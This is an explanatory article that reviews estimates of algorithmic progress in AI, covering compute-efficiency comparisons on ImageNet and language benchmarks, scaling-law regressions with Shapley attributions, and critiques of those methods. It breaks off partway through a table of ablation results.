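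MLPerf, which companies and universities launched in 2018, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. Its closed division requires every entrant to use an equivalent model and restricts changes to the training settings, so differences in time come mainly from hardware and software. The open division allows other models and methods. A faster run can still cost more if it uses more chip time. For example, 640 chips that finish in two minutes use 1,280 chip-minutes, while eight of the same chips that take two hours use 960.

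## How much less compute did the same result need over time?

By 2019, a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 1/44 of the compute, according to Hernandez and Brown. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months since 2012. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computing only 11 times cheaper. However, the 44-fold figure covers one fairly easy target on one dataset, and modest changes in training can change such figures by a factor of two or more.

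### Holding the accuracy fixed

Hernandez and Brown compared how much compute different networks needed to reach the same accuracy. They trained a public version of AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, and then 14 later networks with mostly standard settings. For each one, they noted the epoch in which it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for their own network.

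With a multiply-add counted as one operation, the training compute at the two ends of the comparison (epochs × images × operations per image × 3) is:

AlexNet: 90 × 1.28 million × 0.77 billion × 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^17

EfficientNet-B0: 4 × 1.28 million × 0.39 billion × 3 ≈ 6.0 × 10^15

The next table lists the networks that set efficiency records. The total gain is the product of the two columns before it, apart from rounding.

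| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Unlike GoogLeNet, the ShuffleNets, designed for mobile devices, saved more on operations than on epochs.

More accurate networks did not always need less compute to reach 79.1% accuracy. An 11-layer VGG needed 38% more than AlexNet, although its final accuracy was higher. ResNet-50 needed less than half of AlexNet's compute, but it never held the efficiency record.

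### Translation, games and GPT-2

Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of comparison for a few other results. Seq2seq is an LSTM translation system from 2014, AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI Five plays the video game Dota 2.

| Result to match | Newer system | Reduction in compute | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | EfficientNet-B1 | 10-fold | 4 years |
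| Seq2seq, English to French | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| GNMT, English to French | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| AlphaGo Zero at Go | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five at Dota 2 | A second training run | 5-fold | 2 months |

For translation, they estimated that seq2seq took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The smaller version of the transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 and had matched seq2seq a fifth of the way through its run:

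4.0 × 10^19 ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

That is a halving every six months, much faster than in image classification. The gains in Go and Dota look even faster, but according to the paper, each came mostly from a single research group over a short time, so they can't be compared with the pace of a whole field. Another problem with the Dota figure is that part of the compute in the original ten-month training went to adapting to game updates, which changed the game's balance about every two weeks. All these tasks had also attracted heavy investment and seen large progress, so they may not be typical.

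The ImageNet comparison keeps the training images the same, so it cannot capture gains from better data, which may be large in language modelling. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original training in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers a rough guess at the causes of this 600-fold fall in cost: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware and 8-fold from better text. Only the algorithms and the text would reduce the number of FLOP, by about 40-fold together.

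### Where the 44-fold gain came from

Hernandez and Brown attribute the drop in compute to five changes. They base this partly on a few experiments but mostly on indirect evidence, such as what each network's designers emphasised.

One is sparsity, which means leaving out many of the possible connections between channels. It inspired GoogLeNet's design, so the researchers credit it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. ShuffleNet v2, which achieved a 25-fold gain, also has batch normalisation and residual connections, and these two would then account for the remaining factor of 5.8. When the researchers removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, it failed to learn at all.

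"Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift" had reported a 14-fold saving on an Inception network, which is more than the whole factor of 5.8. Such factors therefore do not transfer reliably from one network to another, and multiplying them together can mislead.

Matching a network's size to the target accuracy also saved compute. Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 by reversing two steps of EfficientNet's compound scaling, and the smaller network reached AlexNet's level with 2.1 times less compute. ResNet-50 had therefore looked inefficient partly because it was built for higher accuracy.

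The last change is automated architecture search, which they link to EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet v2. The measure leaves out the compute used in the search.

### Multiplying efficiency by compute

To estimate the growth in effective compute for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's figure for compute growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain of ShuffleNet v2, since EfficientNet came out only in 2019:

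300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

OpenAI compares adjusting compute for efficiency gains to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. Compute contributes 18.2 doublings and efficiency 4.6, so algorithms account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The 300,000 figure depends on counting AlphaGo Zero's simulated games. If GNMT is treated as the largest run instead, compute grew 14,000-fold and the combined increase is only 350,000-fold.

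The product is an estimate of how much someone would have had to scale up 2012 methods to match the largest systems of 2018. Nobody ran that experiment, so the estimate depends on two assumptions.

Hernandez and Brown's estimate assumes that efficiency improved as much in games and language as in image classification. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They think a 25-fold gain is probably too low, partly because efficiency improved faster in translation.

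It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose the old method's error is a × C^(−k), where C is compute and a and k are constants, and the new method's error is a × (25C)^(−k). On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are parallel lines, and the new method needs 1/25 of the compute to reach any given error. If the new line is steeper, the saving varies with the level of error, so no single factor describes it.

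Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the usual picture of effective compute assumes an innovation saves the same factor of compute at every scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical innovation that saves 2-fold in a model with 10^5 parameters and 10-fold in one with 10^15. If savings vary with scale in this way, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The scales here are very far apart, since ShuffleNet v2 reached AlexNet's level with about 2 × 10^16 FLOP and the run behind the 300,000-fold figure used several million times as much.

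### Sensitivity to training details

AlexNet's own training run affects the result. It took 90 epochs to reach 79.1%, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been:

44 × 62/90 ≈ 30

The last 28 epochs added only 0.3 points but accounted for almost a third of the measured compute. For the later networks, the count ended as soon as they passed the target, usually while they were still improving quickly. The comparisons in translation and Go have the same imbalance, because they include the older system's full training run. The effect on the pace is small, however, since a 30-fold gain would lengthen the halving time only from 16 months to about 18.

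The learning-rate schedule matters more. With the standard schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, many networks reached AlexNet's level at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced it with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency 2- to 4-fold, although final accuracy hardly changed.

GoogLeNet needed 8 epochs with the smooth schedule. If it would have needed 31 without that schedule, its gain over AlexNet would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. ShuffleNet v2 needed 20 epochs, and needing 31 would have reduced its gain from 25-fold to about 16-fold. A better schedule does improve training, but it is not part of the newer architectures, and AlexNet might have benefited from it too.

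Other details lower the estimate. AlexNet's developers had tuned its training for the accuracy it reached, while the later networks used settings meant for higher accuracy. The version of AlexNet in the comparison also seems to have had better starting weights than the original.

### The choice of target

A fixed-result measure also depends on the result chosen. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer designs save little. For a hard target, the old design might need an enormous amount of compute, so almost all of the improvement appears to come from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The last column converts each halving time into a yearly saving.

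| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the estimate can vary about tenfold, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. Networks first passed 88% only in late 2019, leaving little time to measure a trend, and a 250,000-fold yearly saving is not believable. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown likewise found similar halving times at two accuracy levels, 16 months for AlexNet's and 17 months for ResNet-50's.

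Differences in data and method must account for much of the gap between the two studies, because the accuracy threshold does not explain it. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is close to 60%, and at that threshold Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is only half of Hernandez and Brown's. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, left out retrained versions of old networks because these can benefit from newer software. Their main estimate, nine months, comes from a regression instead of a fixed target.

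The problem is worse when few models are near each target. Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) applies the fixed-result method to language models from 2023 to 2025, using an index of ten benchmarks. The compute needed for a score of 45 fell at a rate of almost 30,000-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for a score of 50. The score of 50 had only two record-setting models, released about a month apart. The median rate over all the targets was 16-fold a year.

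### Results that nobody could reach before

The method measures how quickly the compute needed for a result falls after someone first achieves it. It leaves out AlexNet's own advance in reaching 79.1%, because no earlier system had done so and there is no earlier compute figure to compare. Hernandez and Brown think such first achievements probably account for more progress than the later reductions in compute. They suggest that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 network for Atari games, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

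This is a plausible guess, not a measurement. In some cases there may be no finite factor to estimate. For example, Kaiming He and colleagues' plain networks got worse as they grew deeper, so adding layers and compute to the old design might never have produced ResNet's accuracy. For other cases, scaling laws fitted to old designs could give an estimate, but only by extrapolating far beyond the available data.

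*GATE* raises the related concern that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend what the best systems can do. A 44-fold saving at AlexNet's level of accuracy does not mean that the most accurate network of 2019 was as good as a 2012 design trained with 44 times as much compute.

### Retraining a network from 1989

Another way to measure algorithmic progress is to keep the network small and see how far newer methods improve its result. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 experiment in which Karpathy retrained a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16×16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank similar ones from a later collection. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

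| Change | Passes through the data | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Method close to that of 1989 | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

Mistakes fell by about 60% without a larger network. But the final version made 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so training took almost four times as long, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe the improvement as a gain without additional compute. As with the retrained ResNets, extra passes with the old method had brought little improvement.

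More data helped as well. With 50,000 training images, the old method made 54 mistakes and the new one 24.

Altered images, dropout and ReLU accounted for 40 of the 50 mistakes removed. AlexNet already used all three in 2012, so the experiment reflects progress before AlexNet more than progress after it. It also doesn't measure the value of batch normalisation or residual connections, which mainly help much larger networks. A tiny vision transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations did worse than the convolutional network. Karpathy expected that further gains would probably require a larger network, and therefore a faster computer than researchers had in 1989.

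## What shares of progress do statistical studies give to scale and to algorithms?

Statistical studies of published results attribute a little under half of the progress in image classification from AlexNet to the largest Vision Transformer to algorithms. In language modelling, they attribute a quarter to a third of the progress from the recurrent networks of 2012 to GPT-2 to algorithms, and the rest to larger models and datasets. These shares are very uncertain because they depend on an estimated rate of algorithmic progress with very wide margins of error, and because the studies measure the quality of a model's algorithms only by its release date.

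### Adding a date to a scaling law

The studies collect results from many papers and fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date. If later models do better than earlier ones with the same resources, the fit attributes the difference to algorithms. In its simplest form, such a law is:

ln L = a − k × ln C − t × Y

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, Y is the number of years since some starting date, and a, k and t are constants. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and t measures how much a year of better methods helps. Dividing t by k converts a year of progress into compute. If t is 0.04 and k is 0.05, a year is worth:

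e^(0.04/0.05) = e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times the compute

If k were 0.1, the same yearly improvement would be equivalent to only a 1.5-fold increase in compute. An error in the estimated value of compute therefore causes an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

This method uses models at every level of performance, rather than comparing models at one fixed result. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes it as averaging over many thresholds, but notes that it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

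### The rate for image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to 124 ImageNet models. Leaving out random error, their formula for top-1 accuracy P is:

P = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = 0.889 + 0.159 × Y + 0.154 × ln(compute)

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × Y + 0.063 × ln(images)

Y is the number of years since 2012, and compute and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or images limits accuracy. For AlexNet, the last two terms in each line are zero, and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%, close to its actual accuracy.

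The time it takes for better algorithms to halve the compute needed is:

ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or about 8 months

Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of their data and found an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over the eight years from AlexNet to the Vision Transformer, halving every nine months reduces the compute needed 1,600-fold. The reduction is only 14-fold if each halving takes 25 months, and almost 17 million-fold if it takes four.

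The formula also includes a yearly gain in how well algorithms use data, but the estimate (0.019) is small and the true value could be zero. More than half of the models were trained on the same 1.3 million images, so the fit provides little information about the value of data.

### Dividing a gain with Shapley values

Suppose a network came out four years after AlexNet and used eight times the compute but the same images. The formula predicts the accuracy of this network and of two others, one with only the later release date and one with only the extra compute.

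| Methods | Compute | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet's | 60.7% |
| 2016 | AlexNet's | 71.1% |
| 2012 | 8 times AlexNet's | 65.9% |
| 2016 | 8 times AlexNet's | 74.7% |

The total gain is 14.0 points. If the methods change first, they add 10.4 points and compute then adds 3.6. If compute changes first, it adds 5.2 points and the methods then add 8.8. Each factor adds more when it changes first, because further improvements add fewer points as accuracy rises. Compute's share of the gain is therefore 26% if the methods change first and 37% if compute does, and neither order is more correct.

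Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over all possible orders:

algorithms: (10.4 + 8.8)/2 = 9.6 points

compute: (3.6 + 5.2)/2 = 4.4 points

Algorithms then get a little over two thirds of the credit. With a third factor, such as data, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated these shares for pairs of well-known models. A dash means that both models used the same number of images.

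| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | Big Transfer | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-Huge | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-Huge | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Big Transfer | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The shares hardly change if progress is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), which gives more weight to improvements near 100%.

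The 65% for ResNet-50 is based on the whole field's average progress between the release dates of AlexNet and ResNet-50, and does not measure the effect of residual connections. The formula contains no information about a network's design, so it would give the same 65% for a network with AlexNet's design released on the same day as ResNet-50 with the same compute.

### The rate for language models

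Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the same approach for language. They collected perplexities on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023, had all the necessary information. The researchers added dates to DeepMind's scaling law for N parameters and D training tokens:

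L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α′Y) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β′Y)

The constants α′ and β′ measure how quickly algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. In the preprint of March 2024, the estimates were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α′, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β′. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates of improvement add up:

0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 ≈ 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year

Compute needs then halve every ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The median over resamples of the data was 8.4 months.

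Nearly all of this progress appears as better use of data, whereas in image classification it appeared as better use of compute, but neither split is reliable. In the language study, α′ and β′ could each be zero, and when one is high the other tends to be low, so only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The formula also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better text, because either would let a model learn more from the same number of tokens.

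Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. Their preferred version omits the lower limit on the loss (E = 0) because they could not estimate that limit well from their data. Including it barely changed the halving time.

The margin of error grew considerably between the preprint and the published version.

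| Version | Preferred formula | Several formulas combined | Main reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 8.4 months | 7.8 months | 5 to 14 months (95%) |
| Published, December 2024 | 6.1 months | 7.5 months | 2 to 22 months (90%) |

The two intervals in the last column come from different calculations, so comparing them exaggerates the change. For the combined formulas, the 95% interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months after Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and combined a wider variety of formulas instead of only the ten best fits. They are sceptical of the fastest rates in these intervals. A halving every 0.9 months would cut the compute needed by a factor of 10,000 every year.

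### The shares for language models

The next table gives the Shapley shares in both versions. The share for scale is the sum of the shares for parameters and data. The 2018 transformer is an early language model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli.

| From | To | Scale, preprint | Algorithms, preprint | Scale, published | Algorithms, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% | 57% | 44% |
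| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2 | 75% | 25% | 68% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% | 76% | 24% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% | 93% | 7% |

The often-quoted split of 75% to 25% comes from the preprint. Correcting the data moved it by about eight points, so a difference of that size between two studies would mean little. The published version adds that the shares rest on single best estimates and are only illustrative.

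The 95% share given to scale for the step from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2 mostly reflects how close together the two models came out. Baevski and Auli's paper appeared in September 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, five months of algorithmic progress are equivalent to about 1.5 times the compute, regardless of what OpenAI changed in the design.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution by letting the formula give transformers a lower loss than other networks of the same date and size. The compute-equivalent gain was 7.2-fold in the preprint (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 9.6-fold in the published version (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equal to nearly two years of average progress. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out the transformer's biggest practical advantage, making much larger training runs possible.

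### Why scale's share rises

In both fields, the estimated share of progress due to scale increased over time. According to MIT CSAIL, Besiroglu favors the explanation that algorithms kept improving at about the same rate while compute grew faster.

In the vision formula, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to c, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute. Compute therefore contributes more than algorithms only if it grows faster than 2.8-fold a year. ResNet-50 took roughly eight times as much compute as AlexNet and came out just over three years later, so compute grew about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms account for most of the progress. The largest Vision Transformer took about 9,000 times as much compute as AlexNet and came out eight years later, so compute grew 3.1-fold a year and the split is almost even.

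For language, the corresponding threshold for compute growth is about 2.7-fold a year, using the preprint's rate. Compute for OpenAI's models grew much faster, doubling every 1.7 months from the first GPT to GPT-3. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher not involved in the language study, told MIT CSAIL that compute would remain responsible for most progress as long as budgets grew at least fourfold a year.

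A rising share for scale is therefore not evidence that researchers ran out of ideas, especially since both formulas assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed this because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the rate really was constant.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed once, by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. They tried every year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was usually only slightly faster after the cutoff, but the difference was large when the cutoff was 2017. They had little data from before 2017, so the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

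### Noisy benchmarks

By the language study's estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Changes that have little to do with better learning can have effects as large or larger:

- Splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%.
- Undoing the odd spacing and symbols that WikiText-103 adds to its text improved perplexity by about 10%.
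- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, with the amount of data unchanged.

The yearly reduction in loss from letting models use longer stretches of text is smaller, perhaps 10–60% of the reduction from algorithms.

Random differences of this kind only add noise, but a change that most developers adopted at about the same time would look like algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues think the effect is too small to undermine their results. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time was 5.5 months instead of 6.1. When they kept only models trained on the benchmark's own training text, it was 5.7 months.

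The method of counting data made more difference. The study's main estimate uses the size of the training set and ignores repeated passes, although some models were trained for hundreds. Counting tokens again on each pass gave a halving time of 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22 months. Giving less weight to later passes gave 3.4 months. Both figures exclude about 100 models whose number of passes is unknown. Assuming one pass for those models changed the estimates to 1.7 and 5.8 months, respectively, and the interval for the first included the possibility of no progress.

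A different problem is that researchers could adapt their methods to ImageNet in ways that do not help with other images, and the formula would count part of this as algorithmic progress. Beyer and colleagues found that later models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, which suggests that this did happen. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the study's authors called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" and said that the team used it because better ones had no results for older models.

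### Selected results

Both studies draw on the models researchers chose to publish, which are usually the best versions of new methods. Erdil and Besiroglu narrowed this sample further by taking at most three of the top models from each paper and leaving out designs found by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet. Ho and colleagues also used at most three models per paper in their main analysis, and when a paper reported ten or more, they preferred those with the lowest perplexity.

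The estimated rate therefore describes the best reported results of each year and includes the effects of unequal tuning. For example, Melis and colleagues improved LSTM results in 2017 by retuning the models. Part of that gain was possible earlier, but the formula counts all of it as progress made by 2017.

As a check, Ho and colleagues included all the usable models from each paper and allowed for the similarity between results from the same team. This gave a halving time of 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months. This fit is less sensitive to which models they chose, but it still leaves out unpublished results.

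### The 22,000-fold gain

If the compute needed halved every 7.5 months, algorithms reduced it by a factor of about 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues multiply this by a roughly million-fold increase in actual compute to get a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Actual compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The paper's figures for actual compute are inconsistent, since doubling every six months for nine years gives only a 260,000-fold increase, while a chart in the published version shows 17 million-fold. These figures change the share only slightly, to 56% and 62% respectively.

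Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues write that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, and that such a gain would be hard to observe because early researchers did not train language models with huge amounts of compute. No LSTM from 2014 used as much compute as GPT-3, so the result of training one at that scale has to be estimated from the formula.

Their more direct comparisons cover shorter periods. In the published version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM's perplexity halved about every 12 months between 2019 and 2023, which would be a 16-fold saving over four years. The preprint gave a halving time of 15 months for Megatron-LM's perplexity, and also gave 6 months for GPT-2's and 7 for Gopher's. These rates are compatible with the main estimate's wide interval, but they do not confirm a saving in the thousands.

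The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues themselves doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* was able to account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of this kind of fit, in which a single invention that helps more as compute grows looks like steady progress.

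### Better methods and bigger budgets

Better methods and larger models usually arrived together, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of the language study. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this overlap can also bias the estimate in a particular direction.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. If the laboratories with the best methods each year also use the most data, their models do better for both reasons. The formula attributes the gains from better methods to data, so it overestimates how much data helps. The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by the estimated benefit of data, so the estimated rate is too low.

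The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with better methods might need less data to beat its rivals and so decide not to collect more. The formula would then underestimate the value of data and overestimate algorithmic progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the language study, and set the true rate of algorithmic progress at 45% a year. The formula gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's methods and its data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

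Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Controlled experiments that varied only the amount of data gave an exponent β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the language study. If 0.37 is right and the yearly improvement stays the same, algorithmic progress is about nine times slower, and data needs would halve every seven years instead of every nine months.

Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and it is probably too large. The experimental exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, while Ho and colleagues' preferred formula applies its exponents to the whole loss, with no lower limit. If that part were a quarter of the loss, an exponent of 0.37 would correspond to about 0.09 for the whole, and the overestimate would be roughly twofold. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap between the exponents and attributed it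 mainly to the range of compute in their data, where the different scaling laws have similar slopes.

Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" when writing for Epoch AI in 2026. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it changed the numbers very little. Ho still thinks compute needs fall several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers.

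Several newer studies support a fast rate, but with equally wide margins. Epoch AI's 2026 overview lists these estimates of the yearly reduction in compute:

| Study | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| A 2025 study led by Ho, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |

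The newer studies cover more recent models and include some gains from training after the main run, so they cannot settle the rate between 2012 and 2020. They also rely on published results instead of experiments, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost all such estimates. Whitfill suggests addressing it with experiments that vary compute and algorithms independently.

### Compute as a cause of better algorithms

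Even an accurate division of credit would not show what would have happened without the growth in compute. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that researchers discover better algorithms by running many experiments, so compute causes algorithmic progress. Both studies count only the compute used in the final training run, so they credit algorithms with any improvement that came from compute used for failed designs and tuning.

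Another commenter replied that this research mostly uses many small runs, so a limit on the largest runs would not slow it much. Both points can be true, since Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 trial runs for one small LSTM, which takes many computers but no very large run.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence by treating algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. If that is right, the shares for algorithms in both studies include progress that larger budgets helped pay for, and slower growth in compute would have reduced the contributions of both scale and algorithms.

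## Did the best algorithms depend on growing compute?

An algorithm can depend on compute in two ways. Researchers may need a lot of compute to find it, or it may beat older methods only when it runs on a lot of compute. Recent experiments suggest that the transformer depended on compute in the second way, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. Most smaller improvements to language models saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale researchers tested. However, these experiments used small models, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations.

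### General methods and built-in knowledge

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods which can use more computation work best in the long run. Compute gets cheaper every year, but research projects are short, so researchers tend to treat the supply as fixed and improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but such programs eventually stop improving, and a simpler method overtakes them once enough compute is available.

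In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, convolutional networks replaced hand-designed features.

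Algorithms still matter in Sutton's argument. He values search and learning, which are themselves algorithms, because they keep improving with more compute. If he is right, the advantage of the best methods should grow with scale. The Vision Transformer fits this pattern, since it did worse than a ResNet when trained on 1.3 million images and about as well or better when trained on 300 million.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Convolutional networks work well because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in an image, and Brooks expected that learning this from data would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and training method, and collect and label the data. In Brooks's view, learning therefore shifts the human work rather than removing it, and a fair comparison has to count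 the total cost, including energy.

Later results support only part of this reply. The Vision Transformer learned the layout of images from data and still needed less compute than ResNets. But newer convolutional networks matched it, and better training made old ResNets much more accurate. Human design remained important, although less of it encoded facts about images. Sutton and Brooks disagree partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton objects to building in knowledge of the problem itself, while Brooks also counts the work of designing the learning method.

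### Methods that suit the chips

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can also succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989, researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory, which makes them slow at large matrix multiplications. GPUs, developed for graphics, can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

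Other ideas may have lost for the same reason. Capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks, run reasonably well on standard processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have done better on chips that suited them, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern that other ways of generating text become harder to develop as companies optimise chips for transformers.

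Comparisons in FLOP leave out advantages such as the transformer's ability to keep many chips busy. They also leave out the advantage of FlashAttention, a 2022 method that gives the same result as standard attention but moves less data between a GPU's fast and slow memory. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that it cut the training time of a 110-million-parameter model from 484 to 320 minutes without changing the compute needed to reach a given loss.

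### Replacing new parts with old ones

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tests how the gains from better methods change with compute.

The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each one replaced a modern part with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The target was 5.3 because that was the lowest loss every version could reach.

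| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
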